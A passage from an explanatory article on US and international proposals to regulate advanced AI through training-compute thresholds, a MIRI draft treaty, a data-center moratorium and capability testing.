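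Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold over time. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If training a model takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026, training one with the same ability would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2030. A model with that ability would fall below the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold in the first year and the Sanders-Casar threshold in the third.

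The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows the energy secretary to propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. This would protect developers from a regulator that wants to expand its own powers, though the definition could fall years behind the technology if Congress didn't act.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty intended to close this gap. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and require monitoring of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would track AI chips to detect violations. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because a breakthrough could make the limit useless.

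That addresses the weakness directly, but governments would have to police ideas as well as machines, and a restriction on efficiency research could affect people who only want to make a medical model cheaper to run. The United States and China would also have to cooperate closely. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can justify these burdens more easily than someone who thinks the chance is small.

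Sanders has also proposed a blunter limit on computing power. A bill he introduced in March 2026 would impose a moratorium on building new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium doesn't need a definition of superintelligence, but it would block new data centers for reading X-rays as well as those for superintelligence projects, and it would leave existing data centers running.

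The most workable arrangement is probably for a regulator to use computing power to decide which systems to test, and measured abilities to decide which ones to restrict. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does the first part. The regulator could also test a smaller system if there were a specific reason for concern, such as evidence that it was built for hacking. The computing threshold would then only have to be a reasonable guide to which systems need testing, and a harmless video model that crossed it would face some tests but not a ban.
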